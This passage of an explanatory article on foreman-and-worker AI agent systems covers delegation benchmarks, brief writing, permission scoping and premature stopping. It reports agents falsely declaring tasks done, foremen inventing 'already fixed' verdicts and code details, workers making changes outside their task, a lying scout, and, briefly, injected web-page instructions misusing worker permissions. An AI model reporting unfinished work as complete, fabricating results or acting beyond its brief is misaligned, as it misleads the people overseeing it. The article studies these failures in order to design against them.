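5. The foreman approves the change or sends back corrections, for up to three rounds.

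The harness enforces this order and the limits, so a program is also partly in charge. The limits matter because in one early run the foreman wrote 317 exploration tasks for a single bug and crashed the system.

Liu used 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in Python projects. A fix counts only if the project's tests pass. Liu estimated the token figures from typical prompts and sessions rather than measuring them.

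| Configuration | Fixed | Rate | Sonnet tokens per bug | GPT-5-mini tokens per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet foreman, GPT-5-mini worker | 124 of 200 | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Sonnet alone | 120 of 200 | 60% | 30,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 101 of 200 | 51% | 0 | 15,000 |
| GPT-5-mini in both roles | 21 of 50 | 42% | 0 | 75,000 |

The pair did as well as Sonnet alone, but its four-bug lead is too small to show that it did better. It used 23,400 fewer Sonnet tokens, a cut of about 80%, but added 60,000 GPT-5-mini tokens. If all of a model's tokens cost the same, the pair saves money only when a GPT-5-mini token costs less than about 39% of a Sonnet token.

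The foreman's benefit to GPT-5-mini is better supported. If the pair and GPT-5-mini alone were equally good, and the runs were independent samples, a gap of 23 bugs or more would arise about one time in 50. Almost all of the gain depended on the foreman directing the work; a foreman that only reviewed it added two points. But Liu chose the wording of the worker's instructions after comparing three versions on 50 bugs, apparently the first 50 of the 200. On those, the pair fixed 32 and GPT-5-mini alone fixed 22. On the other 150, the pair fixed 92 and GPT-5-mini alone fixed 79, a gap that chance could produce about one time in eight. The foreman probably helps, but by less than the reported 11 points.

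### Does the foreman have to be stronger than the worker?

Liu also concludes that direction works only if there is a real capability gap between foreman and worker, and that structure without one makes things worse. With GPT-5-mini in both roles, the system fixed 21 of 50 bugs, while GPT-5-mini alone fixed 22 of the same 50. A difference of one bug is too small to show that the structure made things worse. Given the sample size, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 17, and Liu warns that identical setups can differ by 10 points on small subsets. The result does suggest that the extra 60,000 tokens per bug brought little or no improvement.

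A better comparison keeps the worker and the 50 bugs the same and changes only the foreman. The system fixed 32 bugs with Sonnet as foreman and 21 with GPT-5-mini. According to Liu, the weaker foreman wrote plausible plans that named nonexistent files or missed the cause of the bug, and the worker carried them out as written. Those failures would look like bad code from the worker unless somebody read the plan.

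This shows that a strong foreman helps a weak worker, but not that the foreman must be stronger than the worker. To separate the two claims, Liu would have needed to run Sonnet in both roles. If that pair also beat Sonnet alone, the foreman's quality would matter rather than its advantage over the worker.

Other studies support giving the foreman the stronger model, with some qualifications. In Hu and colleagues' system, GPT-4o did much better as the planner than an untrained Qwen model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the workers instead. When allowed to reason before answering, a foreman with 8 billion weights scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 on GAIA with workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion weights. Letting the foreman reason helped more than making it four times larger.

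More reasoning doesn't always help, however. In Zhu and colleagues' synthetic tasks, GPT-5 completed only 11.7% of the jobs as foreman, while Llama 4 Maverick completed 36.1%. Turning down GPT-5's reasoning cut its token use by about 69% and raised its share of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2%. Zhu and colleagues think long reasoning leaves less attention for the instructions and the workers' reports. A model's reputation for solving problems alone is therefore a weak guide to how well it will direct others.

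### Weak foremen with strong workers

Liu also cites a study with the opposite result. According to Liu, it found that teams with weak foremen and strong workers outperformed teams of equal models by 31% on certain benchmarks. Liu attributes the study to Khattab and colleagues, but the paper with that title is the scaling study by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT.

Their main experiment covers 260 configurations, exactly the number they get by running each available model in each of five arrangements on six benchmarks. It doesn't test mixed pairs, so the 31% must come from a separate comparison. The 31% is also a relative gain over teams of equal models, whereas Liu's main results compare a team with a single agent. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Liu never tried a weak foreman with a strong worker.

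Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams matched computing budgets and found that the value of a foreman also depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, systems with a foreman averaged 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, since workers could study filings, news and operations separately. In a Minecraft crafting test, systems with a foreman scored 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. One system with a foreman split a three-step recipe into separate jobs for looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the item.

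On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are closest to Liu's, systems with a foreman scored 50.6% and single agents scored 52.2%. Each configuration had only 20 tasks, so this is close to a tie. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. GPT-5-mini alone was above that level in Liu's test but still gained from a foreman. One likely reason is that its foreman was a better model than GPT-5-mini, whereas the foreman in Kim and colleagues' main experiment is never better than its workers.

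Which role needs the stronger model probably depends on which one makes the difficult decisions. Liu's foreman specified the exact code changes, which left the worker little to work out. A worker that must read a long financial filing and decide what matters in it has a harder job, even with a good brief. Even in Liu's system, the worker sometimes supplied the decisive idea. In an early version, the system fixed one bug only because the worker added a parameter missing from the foreman's plan. When Liu ran the same models on the same bug again, the worker didn't add the parameter, and the fix failed.

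## How much to delegate and how to write the brief

How capable a worker must be depends on how much the foreman delegates. The three parts of a brief's delegation scope are the size of the task, the freedom to choose a method, and the permission to act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework proposed at Google DeepMind, also treats the size of an objective and the freedom to pursue it as separate properties, and discusses permissions on their own. The leap-day job shows how each part can go wrong.

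| Part of the scope | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the task | Five workers test one date each, and the foreman has to pay for five briefs and find the pattern itself. | One worker gets the complaint and an order to deal with it, so the foreman has no second report to compare with the first. |
| Choice of method | "Replace 400 with 4." The worker does exactly that, and the parser accepts 29 February 1900. | "Make leap days work." The worker swaps the parser for an outside library that reads other dates differently. |
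| Permission to act | The fixing worker may edit the function but not run the parser, so it can't try the five dates. | An investigator may edit files, and changes the function before anyone knows that the renewals module uses it. |

A foreman can delegate a large task and still limit what each worker may change. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents delegate, includes a job to produce a spreadsheet and a presentation about research papers. The reference solution uses nine workers. Two look over the instructions and the available papers, then five read one paper each, and all seven have read-only access. After that, one worker gets permission to write to the spreadsheet and another to the presentation, so no two workers edit the same file.

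*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incompletely specified tasks, found that agents were less likely to respect constraints when these were unclear, and that they seldom asked for clarification. It advises users to state whether an agent may read a report, open the records behind it or modify the source system, and whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change. A foreman's brief can leave the same gaps as a user's request.

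### What Anthropic learned about briefs

The first versions of Anthropic's research system let the foreman send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker investigated the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now wants every brief to contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The boundaries help keep workers from repeating each other's searches, since they don't have access to each other's briefs.

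Anthropic's early foremen started 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic concluded that agents are bad at judging how much effort a question deserves, so it put rules in the foreman's prompt. Finding a simple fact gets one worker and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison may need two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may use more than ten workers with clearly divided responsibilities. Anthropic reports these as lessons from watching its system run and gives no scores from before and after the changes.

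The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that a brief should include success criteria and tell the worker when to stop and report uncertainty. It also warns against ever delegating "fix everything". The grading criteria in *SwarmBench* count vague roles, such as "check this", and overlapping responsibilities between workers as faults.

A brief can also include what earlier workers found. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematics into proofs a computer can check. The system's foreman can attach to a brief a list of statements known to be false, with their counterexamples, or a memo from a worker that has located useful results.

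Nothing automatically enforces this advice. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that a brief is ordinary text rather than a typed contract, which is a fixed format that software can check for missing or invalid entries. This makes briefs flexible, but their quality depends on how well the foreman writes.

### Briefs that change the question

A foreman can do harm by adding details as well as by omitting them. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions that each asked for several independent facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Such questions should suit delegation. The same model played both foreman and worker, but the foreman had no search tool. The facts dated from both before and after the models' training data ended. The table gives average accuracy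 in per cent.

| Arrangement | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model without search | 53 | 1 |
| Single agent with search | 77 | 75 |
| Foreman that must delegate | 77 | 66 |
| Foreman that may delegate or answer from memory | 74 | 64 |

Both foremen did worse than the single agent on newer facts, even though their workers could together make up to twice as many searches and page visits. One cause was that foremen expanded bare titles into descriptions. The questions about books gave titles without saying they were books, so a model had to guess the medium. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified the medium, it correctly identified 93% of the older titles as books, but only 6% of the newer ones. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it told a worker to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of that name. The worker correctly answered 2015 for the song, so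 the user got the wrong year for the novel.

The single agent guessed too. When GPT-5's first search query for a newer book named a medium, it was the right one 63% of the time. But a single agent has its guess and the search results in the same context, which makes a wrong guess easier to correct. A foreman could copy the user's wording into the brief and mark its own additions as guesses, though Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

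Workers also left failures out of their reports. When a website blocked a page, the single agent still got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% for the foreman that had to delegate. In one case, a foreman kept sending workers to the World Bank's website, which blocks automated visitors, because no worker had reported the block. Telling workers to report failed page visits brought only limited gains.

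The foreman that could choose whether to delegate answered 21% of the items from memory, and in most configurations it did worse than the foreman that had to delegate. GPT-OSS, for example, wrongly dated a 2018 novel to 2021 from memory, but found the right year when it had to use a worker.

These results apply most directly to foremen that can't look up what they are writing about. In practice, many foremen have a search tool and could check a title before briefing anyone. The losses also varied by model. On newer growth figures, GPT-5 fell from 89% as a single agent to 35% when it had to delegate, whereas Qwen, the weakest model, did better when it had to delegate than when it worked alone in six of eight conditions.

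### Strict briefs and free briefs

Liu used the ManagerWorker system and 50 software bugs to test how much freedom of method a worker should have. Under a strict brief, the worker was told to follow the foreman's plan exactly on every attempt. Under a free brief, it could use its own judgement on every attempt. Under the third brief, it had freedom on the first attempt, then received exact corrections if the foreman rejected the result.

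| Brief | Bugs fixed | No valid code change | Change crashed the test software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 26 of 50 | 8 | 6 |
| Free | 27 of 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Free, then strict | 32 of 50 | 0 | 2 |

According to Liu, strict briefs failed when the foreman was wrong about the code, because the worker couldn't adapt. With free briefs, the worker drifted from the plan, made unrelated changes or tried to improve code outside its task. A free first attempt shows the foreman what the code is like, so it can write accurate corrections.

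The evidence for this order is thin. If strict and free-then-strict briefs were equally good, and the runs were independent samples, a gap of six or more bugs would still arise about one time in four. The drop from eight empty results to none is harder to explain by chance. When strict briefs led to a change the tests could run, that change fixed the bug in 26 of 36 cases (72%), compared with 61% for free briefs and 67% for the mixed version. The main weakness of strict briefs was that they often produced nothing usable, so a developer might get much of the benefit by letting the worker depart from the plan only when it can't be carried out.

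Liu also describes three levels at which a foreman can write instructions:

- At the level of operations, it orders single steps, such as reading certain lines of a file.
- At the level of intent, it shares what it has learned and what it wants to achieve, and leaves the steps to the worker.
- At the level of the whole task, it writes something like "fix the bug".

For the leap-day fix, an intent-level instruction could be "The function treats only years divisible by 400 as leap years. Make it follow the Gregorian rule, and keep 1900 and 2023 as ordinary years." Liu thinks this level works best, but found that even strong models drift from it towards single operations or vague requests. The right level also depends on the worker. GPT-5-mini was reliable only with one specific instruction at a time. When asked to investigate how two parts of a program interact, it often described what it planned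 to read but never read it. Liu gives no counts for these observations.

A strong foreman may have particular trouble briefing a weak worker. Tomašev and colleagues expect models of unequal ability to make errors like those that research has found in aviation and medicine, where experienced people overestimate what their juniors know and so give them incomplete instructions, and the juniors hesitate to object.

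### When splitting a job pays

Smaller tasks are easier for a worker, but they require more handovers. Suppose a job consists of $n$ tasks, each with probability $p$ of success, and each handover keeps the necessary information intact with probability $h$. If all these events are independent and the job needs every task to succeed, then

$$\Pr[\text{job succeeds}] = (p\,h)^n$$

If ten small tasks each have a 95% chance of success and a 98% chance of being handed over intact, the whole set succeeds about 49% of the time. Four larger tasks, each with a 90% chance of success and the same handover rate, succeed together about 60% of the time. The small tasks would each need a success rate of about 97% to match that.

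These rates are assumptions, and real failures are rarely independent. If the foreman has misunderstood the job, all ten briefs may contain the same mistake. The formula also leaves out checking. Suppose a test catches every small task that fails, and one retry succeeds at the usual 95% rate. Each task then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the ten-task job as a whole succeeds about 80% of the time, even though the test doesn't catch damaged handovers. If nobody can test the four larger tasks, their combined success rate stays at 60%.

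Splitting therefore makes most sense when it produces pieces that somebody can check. Tomašev and colleagues call this rule contract-first decomposition. If a task's result is too subjective or complex to verify, or verifying it would take too many resources, the foreman should keep dividing the task until the available tests or proofs can verify each piece. The rule works for code with good tests but is less useful for a job like designing a game, where every part can pass its own check and the whole can still be dull. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that some tasks are so short, predictable and unimportant that delegating them takes more effort than doing them directly.

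Large reading jobs are also good candidates for splitting among workers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), six models reviewed sets of files and were either forbidden to use workers or told to use them for substantial parts of the job. With workers, the systems opened 97.3% of the files, up from 86.9%, and read 87.3% of the text on average, up from 67.0%. Reading more gives a system the chance to find problems it would otherwise miss, but doesn't guarantee a better review.

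### What the foreman can't plan for

Liu uses the term "planning gap" for what a foreman misses when it plans from reports. In the example, a ManagerWorker worker added the `start_line` parameter on its own. It wasn't in the exploration reports, so the foreman had no reason to include it in the plan or ask about it. More exploration helps with questions the foreman knows to ask, but the worker discovered this requirement only while writing the code.

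The single agent in the same study never had to plan from summaries, and this sometimes helped. It fixed one bug that ManagerWorker missed, and that fix took a long series of guesses and tests. One bug is too few to measure how much planning from summaries hurts performance, and among the first 50 bugs ManagerWorker fixed four that the single agent missed.

If a worker finds that its brief is wrong, it can depart from the brief or stop and report back. Departing is faster and may rescue the job, as `start_line` did, but it is risky because the worker doesn't know what else depends on the part it changes. In the leap-day job, the fixing worker could safely correct the function's rule, but also changing what the function returns might break the renewals module, which its brief didn't mention.

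Following a bad brief exactly can be just as harmful. In the book test by Stojanovska and colleagues, a foreman asked for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, although the title belonged to a 2026 novel. The worker found the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and the foreman adopted that answer. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. They worry that when this range is wide, a misunderstanding can pass unnoticed from one agent to the next, and they want agents to challenge instructions that are ambiguous in context.

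Developers can't yet count on workers to do this unprompted, since the agents in *AM-Bench* seldom asked for clarification. In *OrchestraBench*, too, models usually guessed what an ambiguous instruction meant and guessed wrong. The brief should therefore specify which departures are acceptable. A sensible rule is to let a worker depart from the brief when the change is easy to undo and stays within the files assigned to it, provided that it reports what it did. Otherwise, it should stop and explain the problem. Stopping adds another round with the foreman, but that is much less work than repairing a change that other workers have already built on.

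### Workers that delegate further

A worker whose task turns out to be too large can also start workers of its own. An early argument against allowing this comes from *S-Agents*, where agents passed the pickaxe order around endlessly. In its tree of agents, only the leader could give orders. But the loop was partly due to the weakness of the models of the time. With GPT-4 planning, a group in which every agent could command every other avoided such loops, though it took 9.3 minutes to mine 50 stones, compared with 7.5 minutes for the tree.

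Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, let every worker delegate. Their system, FirmHive, looks for security flaws in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. A worker examining a directory can start others for its subdirectories and files, and one examining a program can start others for single functions. Zhang and colleagues compared FirmHive with a system in which only the foreman could start workers, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in both. The table gives averages for one device's firmware.

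| Task | Findings, only the foreman delegates | Findings, FirmHive | Tokens per finding, only the foreman delegates | Tokens per finding, FirmHive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys left in the code | 4.0 | 10.3 | 160,000 | 190,000 |
| Outside components and their versions | 9.7 | 28.5 | 190,000 | 200,000 |
| Unsafe use of configuration values | 3.9 | 12.1 | 150,000 | 420,000 |
| Complete attack paths | 2.1 | 36.8 | 980,000 | 470,000 |

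FirmHive found more in every task, and its advantage was greatest on attack paths, where nobody can know at the start how many files and functions a search will involve. It used about eight times as many tokens there, but half as many per finding. In a manual check of findings from all the tasks, 82% of FirmHive's were accurate, compared with 42% for the system whose foreman did all the delegating.

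The number of workers doesn't explain the difference. In a repeated test on ten devices, the system with one delegating foreman used about 150 agents and FirmHive about 190, yet FirmHive confirmed 11 times as many attack paths. But FirmHive also has a shared store where workers record findings and look for connections between them, and removing it made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues also built the one-foreman system themselves. Surprisingly, they report the same average, 36.8 findings, for the ten devices as for the whole collection. The study is good evidence that one foreman can become a bottleneck, but the size of FirmHive's lead is much less certain.

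FirmHive restricts how its workers delegate. Each new task must pair one object, such as a file, with one goal, and tasks may not overlap, so a worker has little opportunity to pass on its own order unchanged. Each worker can take at most 30 steps. The stated depth limit is four, though the paper reports trees up to ten levels deep. Claude Code also lets workers delegate, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* gives a limit of three layers and a default maximum of 20 workers at once.

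Deeper delegation brings back the problem of handovers. If a finding passes through nine reports on its way to the top, and each has a 98% chance of preserving it, the finding has about an 83% chance of arriving intact. FirmHive's shared store reduces this risk because workers that examine files can record their findings there directly. Reports in FirmHive must also include evidence from a tool, and a worker without it must mark its result as partial and explain what is missing.

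### Passing on authority

A worker that delegates also decides which permissions to pass on. Tomašev and colleagues propose that it should never pass on all of its own, only those the new task requires. Suppose the fixing worker in the leap-day job may edit the faulty function and the tests. If it starts another worker to write the test for 2024, that worker should be able to edit the test file and nothing else. Permissions then shrink at every handover, which limits the damage an error or an attack at the bottom of a long chain can do.

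Workers are open to attack because they may read text written by outsiders. A web page, for example, can contain instructions that trick a worker into misusing permissions it legitimately holds. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. For sensitive systems, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves it. They would also limit which permissions an agent may grant to others, since an agent that can use a tool safely may still be a poor judge of who else should have it.

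Permission is easier to delegate than accountability. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that a scientist running an experiment takes care partly because they know the outcome can affect their own future. If an AI agent makes a mistake, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. The paper therefore examines whether the agent's authority matches its task, and whether somebody can see an important change before it takes effect. The threat of blame can't replace either safeguard, however clearly a brief assigns responsibility to the worker.

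Long chains of delegation make it hard to know who did what. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the task to C, A may be unable to observe C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should monitor C and send A a signed report, while A relies on a trusted third party to certify that B monitors properly. They also propose markets where agents bid for tasks, contracts with automatic penalties, and public records of each agent's reliability. They have not tested the framework, and much of it suits agents with different owners. A developer who runs the foreman and all the workers in one harness can read every worker's record, so they have little need for signed reports or bidding. Shrinking permissions at each step of the chain is still worthwhile in that setup, because it limits the damage from a bad brief even if nobody notices the mistake.

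## Why foremen and workers conclude too early

A worker can stop too soon even with a good brief, and so can the foreman that reads its report. An answer, or a claim that the job is finished, is premature if the evidence gathered so far doesn't support it. At least four different events can produce a premature conclusion, but the user sees much the same thing each time, a confident result that came too quickly.

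| Event | In the leap-day job |
|---|---|
| The foreman answers before investigating | It recognises a familiar kind of bug in the complaint and names the cause without briefing anyone. |
| The foreman stops after too few reports | It acts on the results for the five dates without waiting for the code search, and misses the renewals module. |
| A worker reports success on unfinished work | The fixing worker edits the function, runs nothing and reports that leap days now work. |
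| The software halts | A bug in the harness ends the run after the first investigator, so the foreman never makes a decision. |

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on Qwen3.7-Max that concluded a multi-stage research task before doing any investigation. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had a hypothesis and a way to test it, but it announced that it was stopping and was ready for its next instruction. It had written no experiment code and scored zero. This agent worked alone, but a foreman that writes a plan and ends its turn fails in the same way.

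Agents that falsely report success have often made no measurable progress. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents that move around and handle objects, this was true of 65% to 88% of false reports, depending on the model. The agent was no closer to its target and had changed nothing that mattered to the task. *Terminal-World* (2026) gives a subtler example, in which an agent had to repair a document's layout by replacing words with synonyms from a list. It used arbitrary shorter words instead, the layout improved, and it declared the task complete. A foreman that read only the report would have no reason to doubt it.

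A run can end early because the software halts, without any model misjudging anything. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) studied 944 problem reports from 21 projects. The largest category, at 22.0%, was faults in coordinating and running agents. In one report, a chain of agents built with a tool called Flowise stopped after the first agent and never ran the others. The study counts reported problems, so it can't show how often a typical run halts. But a developer whose system stops after one worker should check the harness's log before rewriting the foreman's prompt.

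A harness that works as designed can also end a job by accident. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how agent frameworks decide that a run is over. Some, such as smolagents, have the model call a special completion tool, but others, such as the OpenAI Agents SDK, end the run when the model outputs text of the expected type without a tool call. In these frameworks, a foreman that writes "next, a worker should check the renewals module" but leaves out the tool call ends the job.

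*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines termination as premature when the last output doesn't meet the task's end requirements. This definition is easy to apply when the requirements are clear, but it doesn't count lucky guesses as premature. A foreman that answers from memory and happens to be right has met the requirements without gathering any evidence, and it may get the next question wrong by doing the same thing.

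### When another round is worth its cost

A foreman should start another round if it expects to gain more than the round costs. Let $V$ be the value of a right answer over a wrong one, $c$ the cost of a round, $p$ the probability that the foreman's present answer is right, and $q$ the probability that its answer will be right after one more round. It should continue if

$$V(q - p) > c$$

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and each round subtracts 1. The foreman in the leap-day job is 70% sure that the fault is in the function and sees a 30% chance that it is in one other place. A worker could run a test that points to the true location 85% of the time. Following the test would raise the foreman's chance of being right from 70% to 85%, which adds an average of $10 \times 0.15 = 1.5$ points. This is more than the 1 point the round subtracts, so the foreman should continue.

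Suppose the foreman wrongly believes it has a 95% chance of being right. By its own estimate, even a perfect test could add at most $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, which is less than the 1 that a round uses up, so it stops. But its real chance of being right is still 70%, and the round it skipped was worth 1.5. With these numbers, any foreman that puts its chance of being right above 90% will stop, however good the available test is.

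Forcing this foreman to run the test wouldn't help. Even if the test pointed to the other location, the foreman's confidence in the function would only fall from 95% to about 77%, so it would keep its answer. Another round is useful only if some possible result would change the foreman's answer.

The rule counts only the gain from the next round, which can itself cause an early stop. If one worker has to find a file before another can test it, finding the file gains nothing by itself, so a foreman that judges each round separately won't order the search. Higher stakes increase the possible gain from continuing. If a wrong answer also does damage worth 20, $V$ rises to 30, and a foreman that is 95% sure can gain up to 1.5 by continuing.

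Models don't normally calculate any of this, but the rule helps sort the explanations for early stopping. A foreman may overrate its present answer, expect too little from its workers, or act as if another round would use more resources than it does. Stopping early can also be hard to undo, as OrchestraBench showed when it deliberately introduced the fault of acting too early.

### Foremen that declared bugs "already fixed"

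In early versions of ManagerWorker, the bug-fixing system with a Sonnet foreman, the foreman overrated its answers. Liu tried several designs on the same five bugs. When the foreman could open the project's files, the system solved none or one of them, because the foreman tended to read a file and report that the fix was already there. When the foreman had no file access, the system solved two. It solved three when the foreman could also ask workers for more exploration after reading their first reports.

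Liu's explanation is that models learn to work as single agents, which read files, edit code and draw conclusions in one continuous context. A foreman that can read a file will, out of habit, compare it with what it already knows and reach a conclusion, even though its role is to ask a question and send a worker to find out. If the foreman has no access to the file, it can't judge the file itself.

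The tendency remained in other tests, where the foreman was told that only workers could read files. Sometimes the foreman asked a human to approve read access. At other times it described a fix without starting a worker to make it, or made up details about the state of the code.

The false claims might instead come from memory. The bugs are from well-known public projects whose repaired code is also public, so a model that saw the repaired version in training could confuse it with the faulty file. If so, the false claims should mostly disappear when the code is private, whereas under Liu's explanation they should continue. Liu didn't run that comparison. Sonnet working alone also read the files and still fixed most of the bugs in the main test, so false memory can't fully explain the claims unless running the program usually corrects it.

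Five bugs are too few to settle much. The widest gap between designs was from no bugs solved to three. If the two designs were equally good and the attempts independent, all three successes in the ten attempts would fall to the later design about one time in twelve. That design also had the extra exploration, which may explain part of the gap. The test is better evidence that the failure happens than of how much harm it does.

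Taking away the foreman's access also causes problems. The foremen in Stojanovska and colleagues' study couldn't search, and they sent workers after the wrong books. A developer could let the foreman read files but have the harness reject an "already fixed" verdict until a worker has tried to reproduce the bug.

### Facts that only one agent has

A foreman that stops after too few reports may miss a fact that would have changed its answer. Anthropic studied a related failure in August 2026 with groups of four agents. Each group chose between two options, for example in hiring, investing or buying property. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the worse option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, should have decided the choice in favour of the better one. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The agents discussed the choice and voted, and the group succeeded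 if a majority picked the better option.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded in about 85% of them, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%. Four agents voting at random would give the better option a majority 31% of the time (5 cases in 16), so discussion gave most of the other models' groups little or no advantage over chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could evidently work out the answer, but the groups failed to bring the facts together and act on them. Anthropic compares this with human groups, which tend to settle on what everyone already knows. People either don't mention what only they know or don't press the point once a consensus has formed.

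These groups were peers with no foreman, so the result applies only partly to systems that have one. A foreman can decide without winning a vote. If each worker reports the fact that only it found, the foreman has all the facts, as the single agent did, and should do well, which is an argument for having a foreman.

But reports are summaries, and a worker that hasn't seen the other reports can't tell which of its own findings is decisive. In the leap-day job, a worker might find that the renewals module uses the faulty function but leave that out of its report because the brief covered only the parser. A foreman could also go with the majority instead of judging the evidence in each report, and side with three workers against a fourth that is right. Anthropic's scores don't separate facts that nobody mentioned from facts that the group heard and dismissed, so they don't show which of these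 problems a foreman should expect.

Another experiment in the same report is closer to a foreman's position. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scouts whose reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent's instructions didn't mention that a scout might be unreliable, but it could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

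Telling a foreman to be more sceptical would help against the lying scout but could hurt with a hidden profile, where the right answer depends on believing a lone dissenter. Anthropic makes the same point about trust in general. When reports conflict, it is safer for a foreman to have a worker check the disputed fact, as long as the check is less of a burden than the mistake would be.

### Long projects declared finished

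Early conclusions are especially common in projects that outlast one context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents that had to build a large web application, such as a copy of Anthropic's chat site, over many sessions that each started with a fresh context. After the agents had built some of the features, a later one would see the progress and declare the job done. Cursor's overloaded executor also announced success too early, but it had a foreman's duties, while Anthropic's agents worked one after another.

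To keep agents from concluding too early, Anthropic had one agent turn the request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, before any building began. Later agents could change only the field that records whether a feature passes, so they couldn't make the project look finished by rewording or deleting the remaining features. They could tell whether the project was finished by checking the list for features that still failed.

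The list works only if agents write it completely and update it accurately. Anthropic also found that agents often marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish. If the first agent leaves out a feature, no later agent will notice. This matters because agents tend to set themselves small goals. In a later version of the harness, Anthropic had a planner expand a one-sentence request for a game-making program into 16 features. Without a planner, the coding agent started building straight away and produced a program with fewer features.

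The later harness also had the building agent and a separate evaluator agent agree on what "done" meant before each stage of work. For one stage, they listed 27 criteria. The complete harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a playable game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input. This is one example, and the evaluator and planner both contributed, so it doesn't show what the lists alone cost.

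Anthropic also found a different cause of early stopping, which it calls context anxiety. Some models began to wrap up their work as they approached their own estimate of their context limit. Under the stopping rule, such a model acts as if the downside of another round were much larger than it is. The tendency was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that summarising its earlier work in place wasn't enough. Anthropic had to end the session and start a fresh agent with written notes on the work's progress, which added delay and used more tokens.

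Context anxiety can't easily explain why an agent declares victory soon after starting a session, since its context is still mostly empty. The right remedy therefore depends on when the agent stops. A reset may help if it stops near the context limit, but a list of requirements is the better choice if it stops at the start of a session. Resets may also become unnecessary as models change. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped quitting early near the context limit, so Anthropic dropped them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to argue that developers should keep retesting what their harnesses assume about a model's weaknesses.

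### Rules that keep a job open

The simplest way to prevent an early conclusion is to require a minimum number of rounds. ManagerWorker does this in effect, since its harness always sends workers to explore before the foreman can plan a fix. Easy jobs then go through rounds they don't need, and Rui Liu calls the exploration and planning pure overhead for simple bugs in a single file. With the values used earlier, forcing a round on a foreman that is right 97% of the time loses 1 and gains at most 0.3. A required round also does little good if the foreman only uses it to confirm its existing answer, so the round should go to a task that could prove that answer wrong.

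A harness can instead keep the job open until each requirement has evidence. Jason Liu (2026) tested a strict version in *When May an Agent Stop?*. Before the run, a trusted party lists the claims the answer must contain. To finish, the agent must link each claim to specific tool results. An ordinary program then checks that the tool calls succeeded and that the results exist and cover the right subject and dates. It also recalculates any figure derived from the results. If a check fails, the program reports the reason and the run continues.

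In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, this system never stopped on an unsupported answer. Another controller, which relied on a model's approval and some looser rules, did so 40 times. The stricter system used an average of 0.9 more turns and about 4,650 more tokens per run, which cost about a quarter of a cent extra.

However, the strict system often avoided a wrong ending without reaching a right one. Both systems correctly closed every run that began with complete evidence. Subtracting those runs from Jason Liu's totals shows that, of the 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, the strict system reached a supported answer in 31 and the controller in 26. In the other 35, the strict system found no supported answer within its budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls. For many users, an admission that the job is unfinished is still much better than a false answer.

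The tasks were artificial data lookups and calculations, for which somebody could list every required claim in advance. The program also can't detect a requirement missing from the list, such as the year 1900 in the leap-day job, though an independent verifier might.

### Dispatch, wait or finish

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses early stopping in research questions whose requirements become clear only during the work. A planner divides the question into subtasks and gives each one its own foreman. As reports arrive, the foreman chooses whether to send more workers, wait for those still working, or finish. Without the option to wait, a foreman may close the subtask before an important report arrives.

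When a foreman finishes, it must mark the subtask as resolved or open, so it can stop without claiming that the subtask succeeded. The planner uses this label when it combines the results and decides whether more work is needed. If the plan fails, or the findings suggest that it can't lead to an answer, the planner can rebuild it once. It keeps the supported findings but doesn't count any subtask in the new plan as done.

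In one case, the system had to find a song in a music blog's end-of-year list. The first plan didn't find the right post. The planner kept the candidate albums and the list of rejected posts and added a search based on the blog's weekly features, which led to the post and the correct song. A version that couldn't rebuild its plan gave the wrong song.

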